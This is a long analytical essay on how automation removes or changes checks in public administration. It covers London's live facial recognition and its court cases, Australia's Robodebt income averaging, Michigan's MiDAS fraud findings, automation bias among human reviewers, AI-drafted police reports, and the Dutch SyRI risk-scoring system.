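Live facial recognition is the best current example of examining many people briefly. It uses a machine-learning model, whereas most of the welfare cases used rules. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used it operationally since 2020, according to *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), a critical report by a Green Party member of the London Assembly. The baseline process is an officer comparing faces with a photograph.

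Suppose a sergeant gives a constable a picture of a man wanted for robbery and posts her outside a railway station. She ignores most people and looks hard at the few who resemble him. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the Met's cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, in south London. Even if the constable could look properly at 500 faces an hour, she would need 940 hours to examine that many. At Bankston and Soltani's $50 an hour, her search for one man would cost $47,000, more than any police force would pay for an ordinary robbery.

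Panopticon's *AI and Policing*, a barristers' blog post, describes how software converts every face the cameras capture into a set of numbers. The software then compares these with the numbers for each person on a watchlist, the people the police are trying to find at that place. The constable can keep one face in mind, or perhaps a dozen. With a watchlist of 10,000 people, to take a round figure, the software would have made 4.7 billion comparisons in Croydon.

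The constable keeps no record of the people she lets pass. The camera system creates biometric data about all of them, but if there is no match, it deletes the data within a fraction of a second and blurs their images. The system is therefore closer to the constable in what it retains about these people than one might expect. But she could not memorise 470,000 faces even if her sergeant ordered her to, whereas the deletion depends on a rule that somebody can change, and police could later want the data for another purpose.

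When the software finds a match, officers look at the two images and decide what to do. Unlike the constable, who decides whom to stop from her own observation, they start from an alert. In February 2024 the cameras near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him, asked him to prove who he was, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints, according to the High Court's *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). The legal blog Inforrm explains that the brother was on the watchlist because he was on bail for a suspected assault on Thompson himself. A constable might well have made the same mistake, but only if she had been at London Bridge with the brother's photograph when Thompson walked by.

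The Met is also trialling a method that falls between the constable and the camera, in which 100 officers carry handheld devices that scan a person's face on the street. Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, criticised the trial in November 2026, objecting that officers can scan people without their consent. An officer must still choose and approach each person, so the number of scans depends on officers' time, as it did with the photograph. The method changes how officers identify people more than how many people they examine.

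Live facial recognition still needs labour too, because somebody has to be near the camera to stop the person it matches. Police can now scan an almost unlimited number of people but can still approach only a limited number of them. This gives a force its own reason to avoid false alerts, since each one wastes the time of officers who could have been stopping somebody else.

### False alerts in Croydon

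A false alert happens when the software matches a passer-by to somebody else on the watchlist. Take an illustrative rate of one false alert for every 10,000 people who pass:

**470,000 people × 1/10,000 = 47 false alerts**

If the constable looked at 500 faces an hour for four hours a day and made mistakes at the same rate as the cameras, she would approach the wrong person about once every five days. The cameras would produce 47 false alerts.

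The Croydon pilot led to 173 arrests. If each arrest followed one correct alert and there were no other correct alerts, there would be 220 alerts, 47 of which (21%) would be wrong. A system can therefore be wrong about one in five of the people it flags even if it is right about 99.99% of the people who walk past it.

The rate of false alerts also depends on the length of the watchlist. The software compares each passer-by with everyone on the list, so with 10,000 names, keeping false alerts to one in 10,000 passers-by requires no more than about one false match in 100 million comparisons. If the force doubles the list and changes nothing else, it should expect roughly twice as many false alerts. It can compensate by requiring a closer resemblance before the software raises an alert, but it will then miss more of the people it is looking for. A rate measured with one list and setting may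 therefore not hold for another.

The Met's published results are much better than those in the illustration. In its annual report for the year to September 2025, it recorded ten false alerts among more than three million faces, or about one in 300,000. At that rate, the Croydon cameras would have produced one or two false alerts, about 1% of all alerts on the same assumptions as before. South Wales Police has said that it has had no false alerts for several years and has never made a wrongful arrest because of the technology, Computer Weekly reported.

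These figures come from the forces themselves, which can count a false alert only if somebody finds out that it was false. Other forces may do worse. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, notes that Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias. Still, the Met's true rate would have to be thirty times its reported rate to reach one in 10,000. On present evidence, the main change is not that bad matches lead police to stop large numbers of innocent Londoners.

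The larger change is in how many people the police check, and more accurate cameras would not reduce that number. More than 2,700 people passed the Croydon cameras for every arrest. Commuters were probably counted each time they walked to the station, so a resident may have been checked dozens of times.

More checking also produces more correct matches, and a correct match can lead police to stop someone who has done nothing wrong that day. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching court orders or registration requirements, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). Before the cameras, police could not have picked these people out of a crowd that size. The other 79 were presumably on the watchlist for good reason, and many people will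 think those stops worthwhile. But a count of false alerts would not include them, because the matches were correct.

### The case for scale

The old limit protected wanted people as well as everyone else. A man who failed to appear in court on a rape charge could walk through Croydon every day, confident that no constable would recognise him. Nobody chose that protection, and few people would vote for it. Surden's point about blunt costs favours the police here.

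The cameras do find such people. The Met made 962 arrests with the technology in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them connected with offences against women and girls. The courts wanted 549 of the people arrested and the Met wanted 347, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. Every arrest removes some risk to other people, which the first section's calculation of wrongful harm leaves out.

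It is harder to show that the cameras reduce crime. The Met reported that overall crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5% against the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. The Home Office repeats both figures. A comparison with the previous year can't separate the effect of the cameras from that of other policing in the area, or from a fall already under way. To do that, the Met would need to compare Croydon with similar places that had no cameras. The arrests are much better evidence of the cameras' effect, because each one followed from a match. Police would have found some of those people eventually, though.

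In Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), Sir Mark Rowley, who leads the Met, warned that policing will fail unless the police are allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals. Bankston and Soltani build on a related theory by the American law professor Orin Kerr, who holds that courts tighten the rules when technology strengthens the police and loosen them when it strengthens criminals. On that view, a fall in the cost of policing is no reason for new limits if the cost of committing crimes has fallen just as far. It may have fallen that far for online fraud, but this is less clear for a man avoiding a court date, since technology has done little to help him hide in a crowd.

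Scale can also make treatment more even. The constable may look harder at young Black men than at anyone else, while the software compares every face with the same list and applies the same setting. But people still decide whose names go on the list and where the cameras go. If they put most of the cameras in a few neighbourhoods, the people who live there will go through most of the checks. The software can also make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Showing that treatment is even therefore requires evidence about the list, the camera locations and the errors. Campaigners won their first victory in court because a police force had failed to look for some of that evidence.

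### Bridges, Thompson and Carlo

In that case, *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found two faults in the force's use of live facial recognition. British public bodies have an equality duty to consider how their actions affect different groups, and the force had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. Its policy also did not clearly set out whom officers could look for and where they could put the cameras.

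The second fault mattered because Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights lets a public body interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". Judges take this to mean that people must be able to find the rules, understand roughly when the authorities will use their powers, and rely on safeguards against arbitrary decisions. When a constable did the looking, the force hardly needed a written rule about where to look, because it had few constables to spare. The court insisted on a written rule once cameras had made looking easy.

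Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought the next major case. Carlo said she had avoided protests and public events where the Met was using the cameras. When they sued, the Met had the *Bridges* judgment to work from and was already planning to review its policy. It asked the court to pause the case until the review was finished, so the claimants had to challenge a new policy, dated September 2024.

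This policy allows the cameras only at hotspots for crime or missing persons, for protective security at places such as major events, and where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person will be nearby. To identify crime hotspots, the Met divides London into hexagons and scores each one on three years of crime data. As Inforrm explains, a hexagon qualifies if its crime rate is in the top quarter for the local police command. The Met can also draw on its "operational experience", a phrase the claimants said was too subjective. They also objected that the hotspot rules could justify cameras across more than half of London.

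In April 2026 the High Court rejected the claim. It held that a power may be broad if rules constrain how officers use it, and that the claimants were wrong to consider the location rules in isolation. Officers must also follow rules on purpose and the watchlist, get authorisation from senior colleagues, and assess whether each deployment is proportionate, including its effect on protest. The judges called the arrangement "a far cry" from an individual officer's hunch. They read "operational experience" as the collective knowledge of the force.

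That reasoning is persuasive about arbitrary decisions, and in this respect the cameras may be under better control than the constable ever was. But the hotspot test only ranks places against each other. A quarter of the hexagons in each command's area will be in the top quarter for crime rates however safe the area becomes, so the test sets no level of crime below which the Met must leave the cameras off.

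The claimants also argued that live facial recognition had become materially more intrusive since *Bridges*. The court disagreed. Panopticon, whose publishers include barristers who acted for the Met, reports that the judges had seen no evidence of a significant change in the technology or in how police used it. The court compared two camera systems, one in Wales and one in London. Nobody asked it to compare either of them with an officer holding a photograph, so the ruling doesn't establish that the cameras are equivalent to the process they replaced. The court also refused to admit expert reports on the technology's geographical reach and effectiveness, because they did not help to decide whether the policy was lawful. It therefore seems possible that better evidence about the growth in numbers could lead to a different answer in another case.

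The claimants accepted that police have the power to use live facial recognition and did not argue that it is unlawful in principle. Nor did they argue that the policy was disproportionate, which would have meant asking whether 173 arrests justify checking 470,000 people. They raised the worry that the Metropolitan Police would put cameras mainly where ethnic minorities live, but brought no claim under the equality duty. The court accepted that the Met may have used the same watchlist at two locations, but treated this as a question about how officers had applied the policy, which was outside the case. The Met's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* announced that the policy "complies with human rights law". That describes the result fairly, provided the reader knows that the court did not decide whether the checks justify the loss of privacy.

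### From vans to lampposts

The court declined to consider how the policy might apply to permanent cameras, calling the matter "speculation". The Croydon pilot, in which the Met mounted cameras on lampposts and other street furniture, had finished the month before. In June 2026 the Met announced that it would put static cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reported that critics complained the police were "rushing ahead" without regulation. Thompson has said he intends to appeal.

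Mounting cameras on lampposts changes the cost again, because staff can monitor them remotely and the force needs officers on the street only to make the stops. The government is also spending £11 million to triple the number of mobile camera vans available to forces in England and Wales. In the *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, says he expects facial recognition to spread into existing camera networks, body-worn video and drones. A force might then begin scanning a street without installing anything there.

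The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, has been auditing several police forces' use of facial recognition. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, an ICO official accepts that live facial recognition can help police prevent and detect crime, but warns that a false match can lead to a wrongful accusation or arrest. The ICO wants all forces in England and Wales to learn from the audits. Such audits can show whether a force handles the data properly, but they are less useful for deciding how many people it should scan.

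Parliament may have to decide that. In November 2026 the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promised a statute on biometric technologies and an independent body to enforce it. The new body could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology, and software would have to pass independent tests for bias. By mid-November the government had not introduced the bill. Webster welcomed the plan but complained that it did not set out the tests of necessity and proportionality.

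Those tests will determine whether the law replaces the limit that police wages used to set. The government has said that police will be able to use facial recognition only when they believe that wanted people could be present in an area. In a busy place this would rule out very little. The Croydon pilot averaged nearly one arrest a day over six months, so officers there could honestly have believed this every morning. The condition requires police to have a reason to scan but doesn't limit how much they scan. A closer substitute for the limit set by wages would also restrict the amount, for example by capping the hours a camera runs or the length of the watchlist, or by allowing police to use the cameras only to find people wanted for serious offences.

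## Checks that automation removes, and whether a human reviewer restores them

An officer's wages limit how many cases an agency can handle, but they also pay for the enquiries she makes in each case, such as telephoning a claimant or writing to an employer, to find out whether the agency's first impression was wrong. When the agency automates her work, it saves the wages but often stops making these enquiries.

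Australia's Robodebt scheme, the rule-based system that averaged people's incomes, is probably the best-documented example.

### Robodebt before and after

Australia's Department of Human Services paid welfare benefits through a programme called Centrelink. For years it had compared the earnings people declared to Centrelink with the earnings their employers reported to the tax office, and found about 300,000 discrepancies a year. Investigations were expensive, so the department ranked the discrepancies by risk and investigated only the top 20,000 or so, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies.

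A compliance officer began with the file and, if necessary, contacted the person. She could see that someone who had declared wages from "Maccas" worked for McDonald's. If an overpayment still seemed likely, she sent a legal notice requiring payslips, and if these didn't arrive, she used statutory powers to get payroll records from the employer. She needed to know the person's pay for each fortnight because Australian law bases most benefits on fortnightly earnings, whereas the tax office normally has one figure for the year. The guidelines let her spread that figure evenly over the period only after she had tried "every possible means" to get the actual fortnightly figures.

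In the 2015 budget the government adopted a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by pursuing discrepancies that officers had never got to. The department fully launched the online system in September 2016 and was soon sending as many letters each week as the number of cases officers had investigated in a year.

| | Before | From September 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | About 20,000 cases a year, riskiest first | Up to 20,000 letters a week, with 783,000 cases planned for 2016–17 |
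| Who looks for an explanation | A compliance officer | The recipient, online |
| Who obtains payroll records | The recipient, or the officer if the recipient fails | The recipient only |
| Age of the earnings in question | Usually one annual round at a time | Up to six years |
| If nobody supplies fortnightly pay | Averaging, as a last resort | Averaging, automatically |

The employer enquiry was the expensive part. In *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, Meers, Durvasula and other members of the Ombudsman's staff call the decision to drop it fundamental to the system's efficiency and scale.

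The department's letter gave people 21 days to go online and "confirm" their income. Staff deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number to push people online, according to the Royal Commission's overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length. The department sent the letters to people's last known addresses, although many recipients had left the benefits system years before. Its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. In a 2015 pilot, about 60% of people did not respond.

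People who responded could still give an answer that led to a wrong debt. Mr S, a casual security guard in one of Glenn's case studies, confirmed his annual income because the figure was correct. The system averaged it and billed him $3,777.43. The department reduced the debt to zero after he supplied more detail. By late January 2017 the department had used averaged earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system.

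### The averaging error

This example uses invented benefit rules because the real ones are complicated. Suppose a person can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and then loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. Leah earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first 13 fortnights of the tax year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, and for the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives the full benefit. She has declared everything correctly and owes nothing.

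The tax office reports only that she earned $13,000 that year, so averaging gives:

**$13,000 ÷ 26 fortnights = $500 a fortnight**

**($500 − $100) × 50% = $200 overpaid a fortnight**

**$200 × 13 fortnights on benefit = $2,600 debt**

The calculation has moved half of Leah's wages into the months when she was unemployed. The department at first also added a 10% "recovery fee" to about 71% of debts, according to the Ombudsman's follow-up report, *Centrelink’s Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* (Manthorpe, 2019). The fee would bring her bill to $2,860.

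If Leah's employer had given the tax office the date she left, the software would have spread the $13,000 over the first 13 fortnights and found no debt. But employers didn't have to report a period more precise than the tax year. Ms H, another of Glenn's cases, left a job in November 2010, moved and claimed benefits. The tax data showed her in that job for the whole year, and the department sent her a debt notice for $5,874.53, though she turned out to owe nothing.

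Averaging can also make a debt too small. If Leah had drawn benefit all year and declared no earnings, she would owe $5,850 (assuming a full benefit of at least $450 a fortnight). Averaging would put the debt at $5,200, because it would apply the $100 allowance in fortnights when she had no wages. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* notes that students are particularly unlikely to fit this pattern, since the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

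The department had evidence of the problem before it began. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated manually. Some differences may have been small or in the recipient's favour, so this doesn't mean that 95% of people were billed for money they did not owe. The finding was still a good reason to measure the differences before sending any letters.

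### The Ombudsman's 20%

By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about people who disputed their debts, and the Ombudsman's office began an investigation. The department had disclosed that about 80% of its letters eventually led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate.

Glenn rejected that label. He wrote that the 20% were people who had received a letter about a discrepancy, explained it and ended up with no debt. He thought it was reasonable for the department to ask them about it. He said the proportion was similar under the manual process, where it had risen from 17% in 2007–08 to 25.5% in 2009–10.

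He was right that a request for an explanation is not a wrongful debt. But his comparison couldn't show that the new process was as accurate as the old one, because the two processes reached "no debt" findings differently. Under the old process, an officer made enquiries and then decided whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, people whose averaged income implied a debt could usually avoid it only if they received the letter, understood it and found evidence. People who never opened the letter were counted in the 80% as correctly identified debtors, along with people who really had been overpaid. Leah would have been counted there too if she had missed her letter.

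The 80% also includes debts that were initially set at the wrong amount. After reassessment, the department reduced Ms D's debt from $2,203.24 to $332.21 and Ms B's from $1,441.64 to $267.51. Both women still owed something, so neither is counted in the 20%.

The software also worked through cases with weaker grounds for suspicion. Officers had investigated the riskiest discrepancies, so one would expect more of the people the software checked to owe nothing. In the 2015 pilot, 76.8% of cases in targeted risk categories led to a debt, compared with 69.6% overall. Glenn acknowledged in a footnote that the final rollout might include more discrepancies that were not debts. If the weaker cases still led to debts about 80% of the time, averaging may have created some of those debts.

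Comparing rates also leaves out volume. At a rate of 20%, Robodebt could make 4,000 people a week explain themselves unnecessarily, about as many as the manual process did in a year.

The rest of Glenn's report was more probing. He asked how many debts averaging had overstated, and the department said it had done no modelling. He suggested testing a large sample of debts, including those of people who had not replied, which would have been a step towards a proper equivalence test. He also thought it unfair to expect people to find evidence of their earnings from several years earlier.

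But he concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to" the department. By that standard, an agency can always stop making enquiries without becoming less accurate. Meers and colleagues described the change better a few months later, when they wrote that the method of calculation had stayed the same but the information going into it was "qualitatively different".

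### What the government conceded

Ministers and officials cited Glenn's report as proof that the scheme was lawful. Meanwhile, some recipients appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, whose members set aside their debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, which made them easier to ignore.

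In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence that the person had earned a steady income. Two months later the government settled a court case called *Amato*, and the Federal Court declared that a decision-maker could not conclude from such data that a debt existed. In 2020 the government announced that it would refund debts based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. The concession was about what counts as proof of a debt, so it didn't show that all these people owed nothing, and some of them had probably been overpaid benefits.

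The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) then established how the scheme had won approval. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A briefing to the minister in February 2015 stated that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee the next month left out averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". The document that ministers approved therefore contained the false assumption that automating the task would not change it. The head of the Department of Human Services repeated the assurance to staff in January 2017.

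Officials at Social Services also misled Glenn. They first withheld the 2014 legal advice, then sent it with a false explanation of why it no longer applied. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that one official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, and another by misleading colleagues who were preparing the 2015 proposal. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The deception helps explain why Glenn didn't challenge the scheme's legality, but it doesn't explain the 20% comparison, because his own report contained most of the facts that undermined it.

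Compensation payments will continue for years. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another $475 million for recipients.

### Putting people back

People were involved in Robodebt for much of its life, so requiring a person to approve each debt would not necessarily have fixed it. From July 2015, before the online system was ready, compliance officers handled 100,000 cases under the new approach. They no longer wrote to employers, and if a recipient didn't reply, they averaged the tax data themselves.

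After the outcry of early 2017, the minister restored a manual step before any calculation that used averaging, and staff had to try to phone people who had not responded. According to the Australian Government's response to the Royal Commission, there were 220,439 reviews under the original online system and 928,751 under the two versions that followed, so most reviews took place after the manual step had returned.

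The extra contact helped. Manthorpe found that the proportion of debts the department reduced or cancelled after hearing from the person fell from about 16% to about 8%. But an officer who got no reply could still average the tax data, and these percentages leave out everyone who never got in touch. When the department wrote to 114,653 people to say they could ask for a review, 707 (about 0.6%) did. The enquiry to the employer had been recipients' main protection, and the department could drop it while keeping the officer.

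Michigan's experience also suggests some human involvement is not enough. In October 2013, the state's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, rule-based software that flagged possible fraud by comparing claims with employers' records. The software sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over a quarter, and it sent questions to online accounts that many people had stopped checking. If they didn't answer, it could issue a fraud finding, which carried heavy financial penalties. The agency later reviewed 22,427 automated fraud findings and concluded that 93% were wrong.

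A wider review included cases that staff had worked on. Robert Charette reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018 that 85% of 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of 22,589 findings that had some human involvement. The two groups may have included different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped. But even with human involvement, nearly half of the findings were wrong.

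### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people tend to be bad at monitoring machines. People can't watch closely for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. Their skills fade without practice, yet they must take over in the unusual cases that demand the most skill. And if a machine makes decisions because it can weigh more factors than a person, operators can't check a decision by working it out themselves, so they can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

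Bainbridge was writing about industrial plants and aircraft, but the last point applies to most AI. An officer can check an averaged debt against a payslip, but would find it much harder to tell whether a model that combines two hundred facts should have scored a claimant 0.71 or 0.48.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. They may miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or follow a wrong recommendation despite having evidence against it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, found both kinds of error in a simulated flight task. People with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at monitoring than those with no aid.

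Expertise makes reviewers less likely to be misled by a wrong AI suggestion, but it doesn't remove the problem. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82% to about 46%.

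Deferring to a machine is often sensible. If a system is right 97% of the time, a reviewer who accepts every output will be too, and she may do worse if she trusts her own judgement. But the organisation is paying her to find the 3% of outputs that are wrong, and she will find none of them if she always defers.

### Recruiters with a biased assistant

Employers often answer concerns about biased screening software by saying a person makes the final choice. Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington tested that safeguard in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025).

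In the study, 528 people recruited online chose candidates for 16 occupations, including nurse practitioner and housekeeper. In each round, a participant read a job description and five CVs and picked three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth was unqualified, which helped hide the purpose of the study. The CVs indicated race through names and membership of groups such as an Asian student union.

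Participants made their first choices without advice. In later rounds they saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers based the moderate level on estimates of bias in real models.

Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice favoured either group, they favoured that group too, and when the bias was severe they followed the advice up to 90% of the time. Even people who thought the advice was poor or unimportant could be influenced by it. Participants who first took a test of unconscious associations selected candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes about the job 13% more often, which is useful but much smaller than the effect of severe bias.

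These were not professional recruiters, and nobody's career depended on their choices. The candidates were also equally qualified, which made the advice easy to follow. A recruiter might object if the software rejected a clearly better candidate. But reviewing individual cases can miss bias when candidates are equally good, because either choice is defensible and no single decision looks wrong. The pattern appears only when somebody adds up the decisions, and a recruiter who approves one shortlist at a time never sees the total.

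### Police reports that officers edit

When AI drafts a police report, the officer who checks the draft also witnessed the events. Draft One, which the American company Axon launched in 2024, uses general-purpose AI to write a draft from an officer's body camera audio. The officer fills in missing details, edits the text and signs it.

Police departments buy AI report-writing tools mainly to save time. Ian Adams and colleagues tested this in *No Man's Hand* (2024), a randomised trial with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. Across 755 reports, AI assistance did not significantly change how long officers spent writing. A separate analysis of 6,084 reports over a full year had the same result. This was one department using an early version of the tool, and a trial with today's models might well find a saving. But the researchers did not measure accuracy, and an officer can save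 the most time by signing the draft without reading it carefully.

An officer who writes her own report has to remember what she saw, put it in order and explain why she acted. Her account is then evidence separate from the recording. If she starts from an AI draft based on the recording, she reads a version of events before writing her own. The American Civil Liberties Union warned in 2024 that this could contaminate officers' memories and wanted them to record their recollections before seeing the draft.

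The draft also leaves out anything that made no sound. If the officer searched a man because he silently reached into his jacket, the report lacks its most important fact until she adds it. Writing from a blank page would have prompted her to explain the search, but a fluent account of the conversation may look complete.

Officers will catch absurd mistakes. The television station Fox 13 reported that in Heber City, Utah, an AI-written draft of a police report included a claim that an officer had turned into a frog. The software had picked up audio from *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing in the background. If the film's dialogue had included a plausible threat, the officer might have left it in the report.

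Two states passed laws in 2025 on police reports written with generative AI. Utah's relies mostly on the officer's sign-off. A report written partly or wholly by generative AI must disclose this, and the officer must certify that she has checked it for accuracy. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires disclosure and a signature, but police must keep the first draft for as long as the final report, along with a record of who used the software and which footage it drew on.

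The software's first draft lets other people check the officer's review. A defence lawyer can use it to see which words came from the software, and a supervisor can notice that an officer has signed two hundred reports without changing anything. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in July 2025 that Draft One did not keep its original drafts. Neither state requires the officer to write down what she remembers before she reads the draft.

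### When review does work

Review works best when the reviewer can get information the system didn't have. Ms D's debt fell by 85% because a specialist worked from her payslips. An officer who saw only the annual figure and the averaged result could have studied them at length without finding the mistake.

This kind of review is expensive, so organisations are tempted by a cheaper one. Suppose software proposes 20,000 debts a year. If an officer spends five minutes approving each one, the work takes about 1,700 hours, roughly a year for one person. If officers instead contact the claimant and the employer, and each case takes two hours, the agency needs about 24 of them. A human reviews every debt in both arrangements, but only contacting the claimant and the employer restores the check that the old process had.

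An agency can reduce the cost by making full enquiries only where a mistake is likely or would do serious harm, such as when a claimant has irregular work or has not replied. It should also make enquiries in a random sample of the other cases, or it will miss kinds of mistakes it didn't expect. For decisions that rest on judgement, a reviewer can record her own view before she sees the machine's recommendation. This takes longer, but it prevents the recommendation from shaping her first opinion.

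A reviewer also needs the authority to disagree and enough time to do so without falling behind. In Arkansas, officials had removed the nurses' discretion over care hours altogether, so a nurse who thought the formula was wrong could not award more hours.

Managers can test whether reviewers notice mistakes. Airport security services insert images of fake weapons into the X-rays that screeners examine, then record how many the screeners find. A welfare agency could plant wrong debts among the cases awaiting approval and withdraw them before any letters went out. If reviewers approved 80 out of 100 planted debts, the agency could estimate that its review misses about 80% of such mistakes, instead of assuming that a signature means somebody has checked the case.

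Finally, reviewers' findings have to reach someone who can change the rule. The Australian tribunal corrected individual debts for years while the department kept creating new ones the same way. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts, which would let someone challenge a bad rule without waiting for thousands of appeals.

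Some of the department's staff saw the fault early. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, became concerned that the new process could not gather the information needed to calculate a debt. In early 2016 she told her supervisor and an internal help desk, then raised it with more senior managers, according to the Attorney-General's Department. In January 2017 she emailed the head of the department. The Royal Commission found that the head failed to engage with her concerns, and the department was still averaging people's incomes in 2019.

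## New conclusions drawn from existing records

Software can use records that an organisation has held for years to produce a kind of conclusion that its staff never drew. A clerk who opens a claimant's file to send her a letter looks up her address. A program with the same file can count four addresses and five employers in two years and give her a fraud score of 0.8, which rates her as likely to commit fraud. The score is an inference, a conclusion about a person that somebody or some program derives from a record that doesn't contain it. Robodebt's software was often wrong, but the department used it to answer the same question as before, whether somebody had earned more than they declared.

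An organisation can change what it does with its records in three ways. It can add new data, for example by matching benefit claims with water bills. It can draw a new conclusion from data it already holds, such as a fraud score. Or it can put an old conclusion to a new use, as when a benefits agency lets a school check pupils' addresses against the addresses the agency holds. Function creep is the gradual use of a system or its data for purposes beyond the original one.

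These changes are worth distinguishing because an approval can miss each of them for a different reason. A privacy officer who approved a list of data fields would notice if somebody added water bills. But calculating a score from those fields doesn't change the list, and giving the school access changes neither the list nor the calculation.

### Seventeen kinds of data in the Netherlands

Dutch officials have long combined records to detect benefit fraud. In the Waterproof project, which began in 2005, they compared water companies' consumption figures with the recorded living arrangements of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities. A household that uses hardly any water may be claiming from an address where nobody lives. SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (system risk indication), grew out of such projects and got its own legal basis in 2014. The Hague District Court (2020)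 stopped it in a judgment that describes how the system worked.

The law let SyRI use 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and permits. Public bodies such as a municipality and the tax authority could form an alliance and ask the minister to run the system, usually on one neighbourhood. A processing agency collected their files, replaced names with codes and compared everyone with a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for unlikely ones, and flagged anybody above a cut-off as a potential hit. The agency then restored the names, and government analysts decided who should get a "risk report", which marked a person as worth investigating. The report could stay in a register for two years, police and prosecutors could request it, and nobody had to tell the person about it.

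One of the government's examples was a person who has several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers multiple vehicles within a short time. Neither fact breaks a rule, and an official who could see only one of them would have no reason to question it. Combined with a claim for social assistance, the two facts may suggest an undeclared business.

The government told the court that SyRI changed little, because it only compared existing, factual data using a simple decision tree, and Dutch judges had already accepted file linkage as a way to choose cases for inspection. The court answered that the earlier cases involved limited sets of data and profiles based on objective criteria. SyRI could draw on large amounts of varied data from many sources. The judges could not check whether the decision tree was simple, because the government kept the risk model secret so that people could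 not adapt their behaviour to it.

The judges held that the SyRI law breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also governed the British facial recognition cases. They accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to interfere with private life and that the government should use new technology for it. But a person could hardly defend herself against a risk report without knowing what had counted against her. The judges also found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not use. Each body in an alliance assessed whether its own data were necessary, and no independent body reviewed the combined data before the system ran. The lack of a combined review is probably the most useful part of the ruling for other organisations, because approving harmless files separately does not amount to approving the combined file.

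The judgment is narrower than its reputation suggests. The court saw a risk of bias, because SyRI could process so much data and relied on risk profiles, and outsiders could not check whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. But it did not find that SyRI had discriminated or wrongly accused anyone, and it did not consider the government's use of the system only in "problem districts" necessarily unlawful. It left in force the section of the law that lets the same bodies exchange data. The court also assumed that SyRI was not using machine learning at the time, although the law did not rule it out. The objection to secrecy applies at least as strongly to a machine-learning model, because even its developers may be unable to list what counts against a person.

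### From stolen cars to school places

American communities bought automated licence-plate readers to catch car thieves and find missing people, according to the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). Without the readers, an officer carries a list of stolen cars and looks out for them. A reader checks every passing car against the list, but it also stores the plate, make, colour, time and place. Police can therefore look up where a car has been even if it wasn't on the list when the reader recorded it.

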